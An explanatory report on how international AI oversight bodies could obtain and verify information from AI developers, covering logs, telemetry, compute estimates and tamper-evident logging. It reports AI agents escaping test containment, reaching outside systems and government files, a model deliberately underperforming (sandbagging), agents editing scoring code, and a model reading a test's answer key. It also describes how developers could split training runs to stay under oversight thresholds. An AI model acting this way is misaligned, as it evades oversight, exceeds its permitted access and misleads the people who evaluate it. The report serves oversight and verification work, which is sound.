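# How international AI bodies obtain information from private labs and national agencies

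## Which international AI bodies exist and what they can find out alone

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They train and test these models in data centres that outsiders rarely enter, and the public usually learns of a model when the company announces it. Some governments and many scientists want an international body, set up by several states, to oversee this work. They most often have in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. As of 4 December 2026, no AI body has comparable powers. A new body would have a small staff, no satellites and no right to enter a building, yet it would have to judge activity inside private companies in a few states.

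Such a body could get information in four ways. It could collect material itself from news reports, research papers, company announcements and other public sources. It could receive declarations, which are formal statements by a state or a developer (a company that trains advanced models, also called a lab) about what it has and does. Governments could pass on what their intelligence agencies have found out. Developers could also give the body access to their own records, especially their logs, which are time-stamped entries that computer systems write as they run. The body can collect public material without anyone's consent, but the other three ways depend on governments or developers that may prefer not to share what they know.

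The IAEA works with a similar mix. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) divides the agency's information into what states report, what the agency gathers itself (mostly through inspections), and other information, including open sources and what states volunteer about one another. Krawec thinks the system works because the agency checks these sources against each other. A new AI body would have no inspection findings to use in such checks.

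Verification means using evidence to check whether a party does what it has declared or promised. It involves establishing both whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A tax inspector can confirm the salary on a return by comparing it with the employer's figures, but that comparison won't reveal whether the taxpayer also has an account abroad. Similarly, a developer might describe four training runs truthfully and leave out a fifth. Completeness is usually harder to establish because the checker has to look for something that nobody has pointed to.

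States can watch other states from outside using methods such as satellites and signals interception, which arms-control treaties have called "national technical means" since the American-Soviet agreements of 1972. These methods can show that a site is active but reveal fairly little about what it makes. The satellites belong to the states that launched them, so an international body sees only what those states decide to share.

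### The bodies that exist

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their main task is to produce one report a year "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may also write shorter thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution limits the panel's work to non-military AI. The Secretary-General must find secretariat support within existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. No clause obliges states or companies to answer the panel's questions or lets members see internal documents or visit sites.

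In its *FAQ* on the panel, the United Nations says that the panel does not make rules or enforce standards, and that it leaves policy choices to governments. The UN also calls the panel an "early-warning system", which overstates the role of a group whose mandate is to analyse existing research by others.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own) at the American developer OpenAI escaped their containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the panel counted this as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI. The panel could make that judgement only because the incident had become public. If the companies had kept quiet, nothing in the panel's mandate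 would have enabled it to find out.

Informal consultation is the closest the panel comes to seeing inside the labs. When the panel released a thematic brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier labs and AI safety institutes to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members hold their main posts at large US technology firms. He raises this as a concern about independence, and the resolution does require members to disclose financial and professional interests. These four members probably help the panel gather information to a modest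 degree. They know how a lab works and which questions to ask, but they serve as individuals, and their employers have no obligation to give the panel records.

The AI panel can publish conclusions that governments or companies dislike, provided that public evidence supports them. Governments cannot review and approve its summaries line by line, as they do with those of the UN's climate panel, and the UN secretariat neither directs its work nor approves its findings. The panel's future is less secure, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the 2027–28 session.

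The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's report and exchange experience. It has no enforcement role and no investigators. Its first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the government institutes that test AI models. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. Its founding mission statement describes a forum for technical cooperation, in which members compare testing methods, run joint exercises and try to agree on how to interpret results. The Network is not based on a treaty and cannot demand anything from a developer.

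The Network therefore depends on what its members know and are willing to share. Two of the best-placed members, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rely in turn on the labs' cooperation. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, points out that both test frontier models, the most capable ones, under voluntary agreements with the major labs. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers, but only as a regional regulator. An institute can learn a good deal about one model by testing it under a voluntary agreement, but this doesn't give it a general view of what the company is doing. The other members of the Network have no right to the results.

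According to Accascina, no international organisation employs technical experts who could investigate what a lab is doing. He adds that states have not arranged to evaluate training runs together and have no common system for reporting incidents to one another. In his account, the UN deals with the use of AI but has no meaningful presence where companies develop it.

### Proposals for something stronger

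On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal at the UN in New York. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal had 22 signatories at its launch, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa and the President of the European Commission. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with evaluators "granted sufficient access to assess risks". It also asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN member states to explore setting up an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Anews reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

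Two of these requests concern information directly. Evaluators with enough access would see some of what developers' records contain, and shared incident reports would be a kind of declaration. The appeal leaves open whether the evaluators would answer to the new institution or to national governments, and what would happen to a company that refused. It does not bind anyone, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories, and most of the companies in question are in the United States and China.

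Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. He acknowledged that countries do not trust one another while they compete strategically over advanced technology. He therefore proposed a modest start, with comparable testing methods and cross-border reporting of incidents. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support by 23 November. It remains open whether the convention would give an international body its own powers or leave everything to national governments.

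About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, published an open letter on 13 October. Their demands are narrower and more technical than the politicians'. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep an eventually public registry of significant security incidents. Until then, they argue, developers should at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks and under independent oversight. They consider voluntary industry commitments insufficient.

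An incident registry looks like the easiest part of this to build, and it would be useful because a body that receives reports from many companies can notice when the same failure keeps happening at different ones. But the registry would contain only what someone reported. No one could tell from the registry alone whether a company with no reported incidents was careful, had concealed an incident, or had failed to notice one.

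Accascina's own suggestion would not require a treaty. He would have the UN form a small permanent evaluation unit from assets it already owns and invite the labs to extend to it the voluntary agreements they honour with British and American testers. He argues that the labs might benefit because a UN certificate would be more credible in countries that put little trust in an American or British one. This seems the easiest way to give multilateral staff access to a frontier model, but, like the British and American testers now, they would see only what the labs agree to show them.

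### The American objection and the votes since

The United States has opposed even the weak bodies. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). In September, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

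American officials have given several reasons. They cite sovereignty, and say the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. They have also argued that authoritarian governments may gain influence over international bodies, and have criticised the UN's process for choosing the panel's members as opaque.

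This objection is weak against the existing panel. The delegate warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" AI, and the panel has no means of doing either. The objection is much stronger against a future body with real access. That body would hold commercially valuable and possibly dangerous information about American companies, and its member states would include the governments of their competitors. Its designers would have to explain how it would keep that information from leaking, which the appeals of September and October do not cover. Washington does not reject every exchange of information. In September it proposed a channel to China for notification of AI incidents that bear on national security, as Slodkowski (2026) reported in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*. It seems to prefer arrangements in which it picks the partner and decides what to send.

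A General Assembly majority, even one of 117 to 2, can appoint a panel but cannot make a company in California hand over its records. Accascina replies that nuclear oversight looked just as hopeless in 1953, when two rival powers held the relevant capability, yet within four years Washington and Moscow came to prefer mutual visibility. The precedent is real but partly supports the opposite conclusion, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers accept them only on terms they offer themselves. In AI, the two leading powers are the states that an inspectorate would most need to inspect.

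China publicly takes the opposite position to Washington. At the Security Council in September, its representative called for restrictions and close cooperation and accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). But China did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish appeal either, and the speech does not oblige Chinese developers to open their records.

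In the most recent decision, in late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia, and Brazil, India and China voted for it. The United States and the European Union objected, even though the President of the European Commission had signed the call for a verification institution two months before. Russia's deputy ambassador attributed Western resistance to passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), the draft's 13 points reaffirm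 the UN's central role in discussing AI and call for respect for human rights. None of the press accounts mentions a new power to obtain information. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

On 15 December the Assembly also holds an informal plenary on responsible AI. Biometric Update expects the meeting to discuss who should set the rules for identifying, authenticating and securing autonomous AI systems and holding them to account. It says the meeting is meant to build political support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Informal meetings of the Assembly do not adopt resolutions, so the plenary will not give any body new powers.

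### What a body can collect by itself

The remaining source is material anyone can read. The IAEA has decades of experience collecting it, and its Open Source Information System (OSIS) gives a fair idea of what the work involves. According to Krawec, software searches the web for chosen keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. It retrieves news reports, government publications, commercial announcements, scientific articles, blog and social media posts, and sometimes photographs, video or audio. New items arrive twice a day. The system automatically tags each one with the country, facility, publisher and relevant part of the fuel cycle, and estimates its importance.

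Analysts then check the items for the countries they are responsible for, confirming or discarding each one and correcting wrong tags. Krawec says this takes from five minutes to an hour a day. The items they keep feed into the agency's annual review of each state's nuclear programme.

OSIS takes little time because it does not have to support a conclusion by itself. Suppose a journal article mentions experiments at a laboratory that a state never declared. The analyst can compare the article with the state's declaration, the agency can ask the state to explain, and inspectors may be able to visit the laboratory. The article is valuable mainly because the agency has a declaration to compare it with and can follow up.

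Krawec proposes a public counterpart for AI, a database that would gather announcements of new models, research papers, corporate disclosures, conference proceedings, patent filings, social media posts and shipping information on computing hardware. Entries would be tagged by country, company, model and equipment. An independent research group with adequate funding could build it without a treaty or the agreement of any government or developer. She concedes that coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete", but expects the database to improve general awareness, reveal trends in how companies release models and bring together reports of safety incidents.

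The proposal comes from her wider review of 24 IAEA tools, which assessed how hard each would be to adapt technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could happen. Of the three tools she discusses at length, the open-source database is the most feasible. Voluntary reporting by developers comes second. Companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or detailed results of adversarial testing. A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre comes last, because it requires a central authority that can compel companies to submit one. The less feasible tools would generally reveal more. A verified list of chips would establish an upper limit on how much computing a developer could do at that site, which public sources such as press releases cannot do.

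A database of public sources would miss most of what happens before AI systems are released. Biometric Update lists three cases from 2026: OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal, and Anthropic systems reached outside computers after a configuration error. All three happened during testing, before the systems had any customers. A web search on the day of such an incident would normally have found nothing. Once a company or government chose to speak, a search would have found that party's account.

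Much of the remaining material has the same weakness. Developers write the release announcements, the system cards and a good share of the research papers, so a database of these documents consists largely of informal declarations. Leaks, court filings and reports by journalists or former employees are more independent, but they appear irregularly, and probably more often in countries with a free press. A company that publishes no incidents may have had none, or may have decided not to mention them.

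An international body could partly get around this by looking at physical traces. Krawec suggests studying whether satellite photographs, radar images and heat signatures can show how a data centre is operating, and some of that imagery is sold commercially. Heat from a cooling plant could help show whether a building is in use and roughly how much power it draws, but not whether the company is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

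## What developers' logs and telemetry record

A developer's computers record nearly everything they do, so the developer knows whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Data-centre engineers have the power readings, researchers have the training logs, and a security team usually has the network records. An international body would have to know which records it needs for each question, because if it simply asked a company for its logs, it would receive either an unusable mass of data or whatever the company chose to send.

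### Chips, job schedulers and training runs

Data-centre equipment constantly sends out measurements called telemetry. For an AI chip, these usually include how busy the chip is, its temperature, its memory use and its power draw. A checker could use them to work out how many chips were running and for how long, and from that the most training the site could have done. It is much harder to tell what the chips were working on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how countries such as the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They think it would probably be difficult to classify the work from power consumption if a well-resourced state was trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code might make this feasible by giving the checker correctly labelled examples of the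 measurements each kind of work produces.

On a large cluster, a program called a job scheduler assigns chips to jobs. It records who submitted each job, how many chips the job used, and when it started and ended. A developer that declared four training runs and left out a fifth would probably still have all five in its scheduler records, so an inspector checking for undeclared runs would want to look there first. But whoever submits a job picks its name, which may not reveal the job's purpose. Chips that the developer rents from another company may appear only in that company's records.

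The training software keeps a more detailed log of each run. It records the settings, the number of steps completed, the amount of training data used so far and the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall as training proceeds. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can restart after a breakdown. The log is the best source for how much computation went into training a model, because it is a record of the work done rather than the hours the hardware was switched on. It contains little information about what the finished model can do, and the name of a dataset doesn't show what is in it.

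Scher and Thiergart describe a way to combine such records, which they call "compute accounting". The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a checker confirms the entries. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run. To confirm an entry, the checker might repeat part of the job in a second data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a data centre would be hard to set up.

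### Working out the size of a training run

Regulators use the amount of computation as a rough proxy for how capable, and how risky, a model might be. Under the EU's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. An outsider can estimate the total with a short formula:

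training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and run them for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

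10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about three times the EU's threshold.

A checker could count the chips on site, take the training dates from the scheduler, and look up the chips' peak speed in the manufacturer's data sheet. The peak speed must be for the number format used, since 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles it. A reliable utilisation figure has to come from the developer's training log. Chip telemetry often includes a number also called utilisation, but it usually measures the share of time a chip was busy, and a chip can be busy all day while running at a third of its peak speed.

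| Run | Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 90 days | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 10,000 chips, 90 days | 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 10,000 chips, 30 days | 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes, barely |
| 10,000 chips, 30 days | 35% | 0.91 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 2,500 chips, 90 days (one of four sites) | 40% | 0.78 × 10²⁵ | No |

An error in utilisation hardly matters for the 90-day run, which would fall under the threshold only if utilisation were below 13%. For the 30-day run, a difference of five percentage points determines whether the total crosses the threshold, so a developer that wanted to stay unregulated would have a reason to report the lower number.

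Splitting a run causes a worse problem. If the developer spreads the original 10,000 chips evenly over four sites, each site records a job below the threshold, although the model gets just as much training. A checker can add the four jobs together only after learning that they trained the same model, for example from matching checkpoints or heavy traffic between the sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, and they mention 5,000 chips as an amount that could contribute to a large joint run. A developer could also split a run over time, by saving a checkpoint and resuming months later under another job name.

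By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation needs about 6.9 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million available in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for at least 68% of them to rule out such a run. The required share rises with the number of clusters, because unexplained hours add up across sites. If ten such clusters each left 10% of their hours unexplained, the total would be enough for three runs of that size.

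### Copies of the model and network traffic

Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Access records list which person's or program's account opened, copied or moved the weights, and when. They help show whether someone has stolen a model and whether the developer runs undeclared copies. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends that companies also log access permissions, new deployments and who changed a model. Access records may not identify a thief, who may be using an employee's account, and they can't track the weights after they leave the company's systems.

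AI agents could make such copies themselves. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), covers AI agents that act outside their instructions during training and testing. The agencies ask developers to map and restrict every channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. They also recommend limiting agents to approved network destinations where possible and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.

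The gateway's log records which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data passed. An investigator can use it to find out whether anything left the test environment and where it went. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that obscures where traffic comes from, and that staff contained the incident within an hour.

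Traffic to an approved address is less likely to attract attention. Robinson (2026) recounts a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in which the approved list included the code-hosting site GitHub so that the test machines could fetch software packages. The model used the connection to download the test's files and read the answer key. A log of that traffic would show a connection to a permitted site. If the connection was encrypted, as most are, only a gateway that decrypts traffic could record what the model fetched.

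### Agent transcripts and test results

The best record of an agent's behaviour is its transcript, which contains its instructions, its reasoning text, the actions it took and their results. Developers produce large numbers of transcripts when they test models, but usually publish only the scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a score alone supports almost none of the conclusions people draw from it. It may overstate or understate what the agent can do, it may not predict performance in real work, and it may not show that the agent behaved dangerously on the way to a correct answer.

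They read hundreds of transcripts from public tests and compared their findings with reports from specialist evaluators. Some agents had found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, and others had changed the scoring code so that it reported success. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. The software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a coding test. Customer-service agents refunded or charged people more than twice the correct amount.

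The o3 example matters most for an overseer because a deliberately low score could make a capable model look harmless, and the score alone would not reveal this. Reasoning text can help because it often reveals an intention before the agent acts on it, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, but a model can also act for reasons it never writes down.

The researchers' own case study used τ-Bench Airline, which tests how well an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers while following a policy document. They took results from 13 models and looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, especially those where the more capable models did worse. AI models then judged whether the failures were real, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading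 errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Removing the faulty half of the test was bound to roughly double the average score, because the models had passed almost none of those tasks. The search also began with tasks that models failed, so it was better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. It is still striking that half of an established test was faulty and that this was not visible in the published scores. The researchers also measured how often simulated customers persuaded an agent to break the rules. This happened about four times as often with GPT-4 Turbo as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two had similar scores.

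Better tests would remove some of the need for transcripts, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that test designers can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They answer the objection that only results matter by arguing that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. The most troubling objection for an international body is that transcripts can run to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so people need AI models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a text is easier than carrying out the task. That seems right for something concrete, such as a deleted database, but less certain for a subtle deception by a model as capable as the one reading the transcript.

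Readers also need to know the context in which a transcript was produced. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) examined logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and needed the full context of the test to interpret them. The agents were told that they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but not explicitly that this was an evaluation. Without such details, a reader could mistake an agent doing its assigned exercise for one attacking a real system.

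Test results are useful to an overseer mainly when they come with the exact version of the model, the test settings and at least some transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to the transcripts, with names and other sensitive details removed.

### Customer use and incident files

After release, the main records come from customers' use of the model. According to TechTarget, a good log covers who or what made each request, the model version, the time, the input and output, any tools the model used and whether the action succeeded. Developers also run software that looks for abuse, such as attempts to get help with weapons or hacking, and keep records of what it flagged and what staff did about it. These records show how people use a model and whether its safeguards work, but not what someone did with an answer afterwards or what misuse the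 software missed. If a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and the company gets no usage records from them. In March, NIST (2026) reported that workshop participants and researchers had repeatedly called for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including how to monitor incidents.

When something goes wrong, a developer uses all of these records to build an incident file. The October practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA define common terms for this work, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits, even if no outsider is harmed. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. The agencies exclude cases in which an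 attacker planted the instructions, because the agent was then acting on instructions.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Nobody had hacked anything, so an ordinary log of security breaches might well have left it out.

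The agencies also list the records that a developer should have. According to National Law Review's summary, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and make sure that agents cannot reach the monitoring logs. After an incident, they should preserve weights, checkpoints, the test environment and network logs as far as the investigation requires, together with any rejected actions and tool calls, which show what the agent tried to do before a control stopped it. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

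An international body could use this list almost unchanged as a request to a developer. However, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that the monitoring layers omit identity records, such as the access tokens and permissions an agent uses in other people's systems. His company sells security services, but the point is sound because the system an agent enters creates those records, not the agent. The practices and reports are also voluntary, and the agencies ask developers to send the reports to NIST and the NSA, with no provision for sharing them with anyone abroad.

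Incident files cover only what the company noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't detect it until late September. Hoefer adds that a candid file shows what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. Companies therefore have a reason to write cautiously in the documents that could be most useful to an overseer.

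### Why raw logs are hard to use

If a developer agreed to hand over everything it records, the first obstacle would be volume. Robinson reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had reached outside systems. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about twelve working years to read them all. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Overseers can use samples to estimate how common something is, but to find rare and serious events they need to search the whole collection or know where to look.

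The records of a single incident can be just as unwieldy. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) quotes Brian Kuan, who develops a logging tool and plans to sell a related service, on Hugging Face's write-up of the July intrusion there. By Kuan's account of the write-up, the agent carried out roughly 17,600 actions in five days, reconstructing them by hand was impractical, and the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. AI models can do much of the reading, but their summaries should not replace the original entries. In its logging guidance for federal agencies, CISA classes such summaries as derived data rather than authoritative records and wants agencies to keep the summaries linked to those records, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*.

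Companies also keep their logs in different formats. Kirgis and colleagues counted several new tools for analysing transcripts in 2025 and want the tools' formats to be compatible. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants asked for common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that ordinary network and device monitoring can miss changes in a model's behaviour. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may extend its general guidance on log management to cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence. Until a standard exists, an international body would have to convert companies' records into a common format before comparing them.

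Some of the logs may no longer exist. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* explains that US government memorandum M-26-14 requires federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. The memorandum does not cover private developers, but recent delays suggest that six months is a sensible minimum for them too. According to TechRadar, the false police tip went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent got into non-public government files, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of these incidents left to examine by then. Rerunning the test may not recover the evidence, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. Robinson warns that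 the fullest account of an incident may lie in telemetry that nobody routinely keeps or watches, and advises organisations to set retention periods before an investigator asks.

Keeping logs longer conflicts with privacy, because prompts and transcripts can contain medical questions, passwords, customers' documents and the names of people who never used the model. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' call for preservation with their own duty to keep no more personal data than necessary, and to do so before an incident. Automatic redaction helps only partly. Kuan's tool replaces the raw values with fingerprints and redacted summaries, but it finds sensitive details by matching common patterns, which card numbers have and sentences about someone's illness usually don't.

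Even complete and readable logs need explanation from people inside the company. An agent's instructions may come from a mix of the test, the software around the model and the developer's hidden settings, and Kirgis and colleagues note that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Job names, internal tool names and error codes mean little to outsiders. When the research groups METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they still relied on its staff to collect further data and answer their questions.

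## How to check that logs are authentic and complete

An inspector must check whether each record in a developer's logs was accurate when it was written, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether any records are missing. A log can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a scheduler log lists four training runs. One entry may give the wrong number of chips because someone configured the software to misreport it. An employee may have shortened another entry after hearing about the inspection. A fifth run may be missing because it ran on machines that don't report to this scheduler.

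Well-tested cryptographic methods can detect changes made to a log after it is written, using little computing power. False or missing entries are harder to find because the inspector needs evidence from outside the log, such as signed data from the chips, recordings of network traffic, electricity readings or a repeat of the computation.

### Sealing a log against later changes

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Someone who has only the hash can therefore recognise the file later, even if they have never seen it before.

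The log works as follows:

1. The recording software hashes each entry as it writes it.
2. It copies the hash of each entry into the next one. If someone later edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3.
3. At regular intervals, the software joins a batch of hashes in a tree. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single top hash remains.
4. The developer lodges the top hash with an outside party, which notes when it arrived.
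5. When an inspector later asks for an entry, the developer hands it over with the few other hashes needed to recalculate the top one. The inspector does the calculation and compares the result with the hash that the outside party holds.

Take a batch of eight entries, and write H for the hash function and h₃ for the hash of entry 3. To check entry 3, the inspector needs h₄, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8:

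h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), then h₁₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), then top = H(h₁₄, h₅₈)

The developer supplies three hashes and reveals none of the other seven entries. Each doubling of the batch adds only one hash, so a proof for a batch of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design of this kind that needs about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

An outside party must hold a log's hashes, because a developer with the only copy of the log could rewrite an entry and then recalculate every hash after it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a prototype that logs the actions of AI agents. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 entries. Hash chaining alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later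 entry contains that entry's hash, but the hash tree detected them. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log prepared for a different inspector. Only a comparison with the hashes lodged with the outside party revealed it.

The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds about 48 microseconds to each recorded action and stores 512 bytes for it. They put the hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and estimate that 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network or $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. An international body probably wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a time-stamping service or an ordinary public log may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed beforehand whom to trust with the hashes. The body could keep the hashes itself and also publish them, so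 that nobody could accuse it of altering them.

The method is mature. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it from linked time-stamps, through later work on protecting logs on untrusted machines, to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Using such logs for AI agents is new, and *Agent Flight Recorder* reports results mostly on artificial data.

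Entries are vulnerable to undetected changes until the developer lodges the next top hash. At one entry a second and 100 entries to a batch, this gap lasts up to 100 seconds. A developer could widen it by lodging hashes late, so the outside party should watch for delays. The developer must also keep the entries themselves, because without them the hash proves only that something once existed.

A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for completeness, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an intruder who controls the machine can write false new ones. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) has a similarly narrow aim, to let auditors tell whether critical records selected by someone at the organisation still match what the organisation originally committed to.

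Sealing the logs still makes every other check more useful, because the developer can't adjust them after learning which parts an inspector will question.

### Statements signed by chips

Attestation helps show that the approved software produced a record. A chip in the machine holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software about to run and signs the hash with the key. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of a version that experts have already examined. If the two match, the logging program is the one the experts examined.

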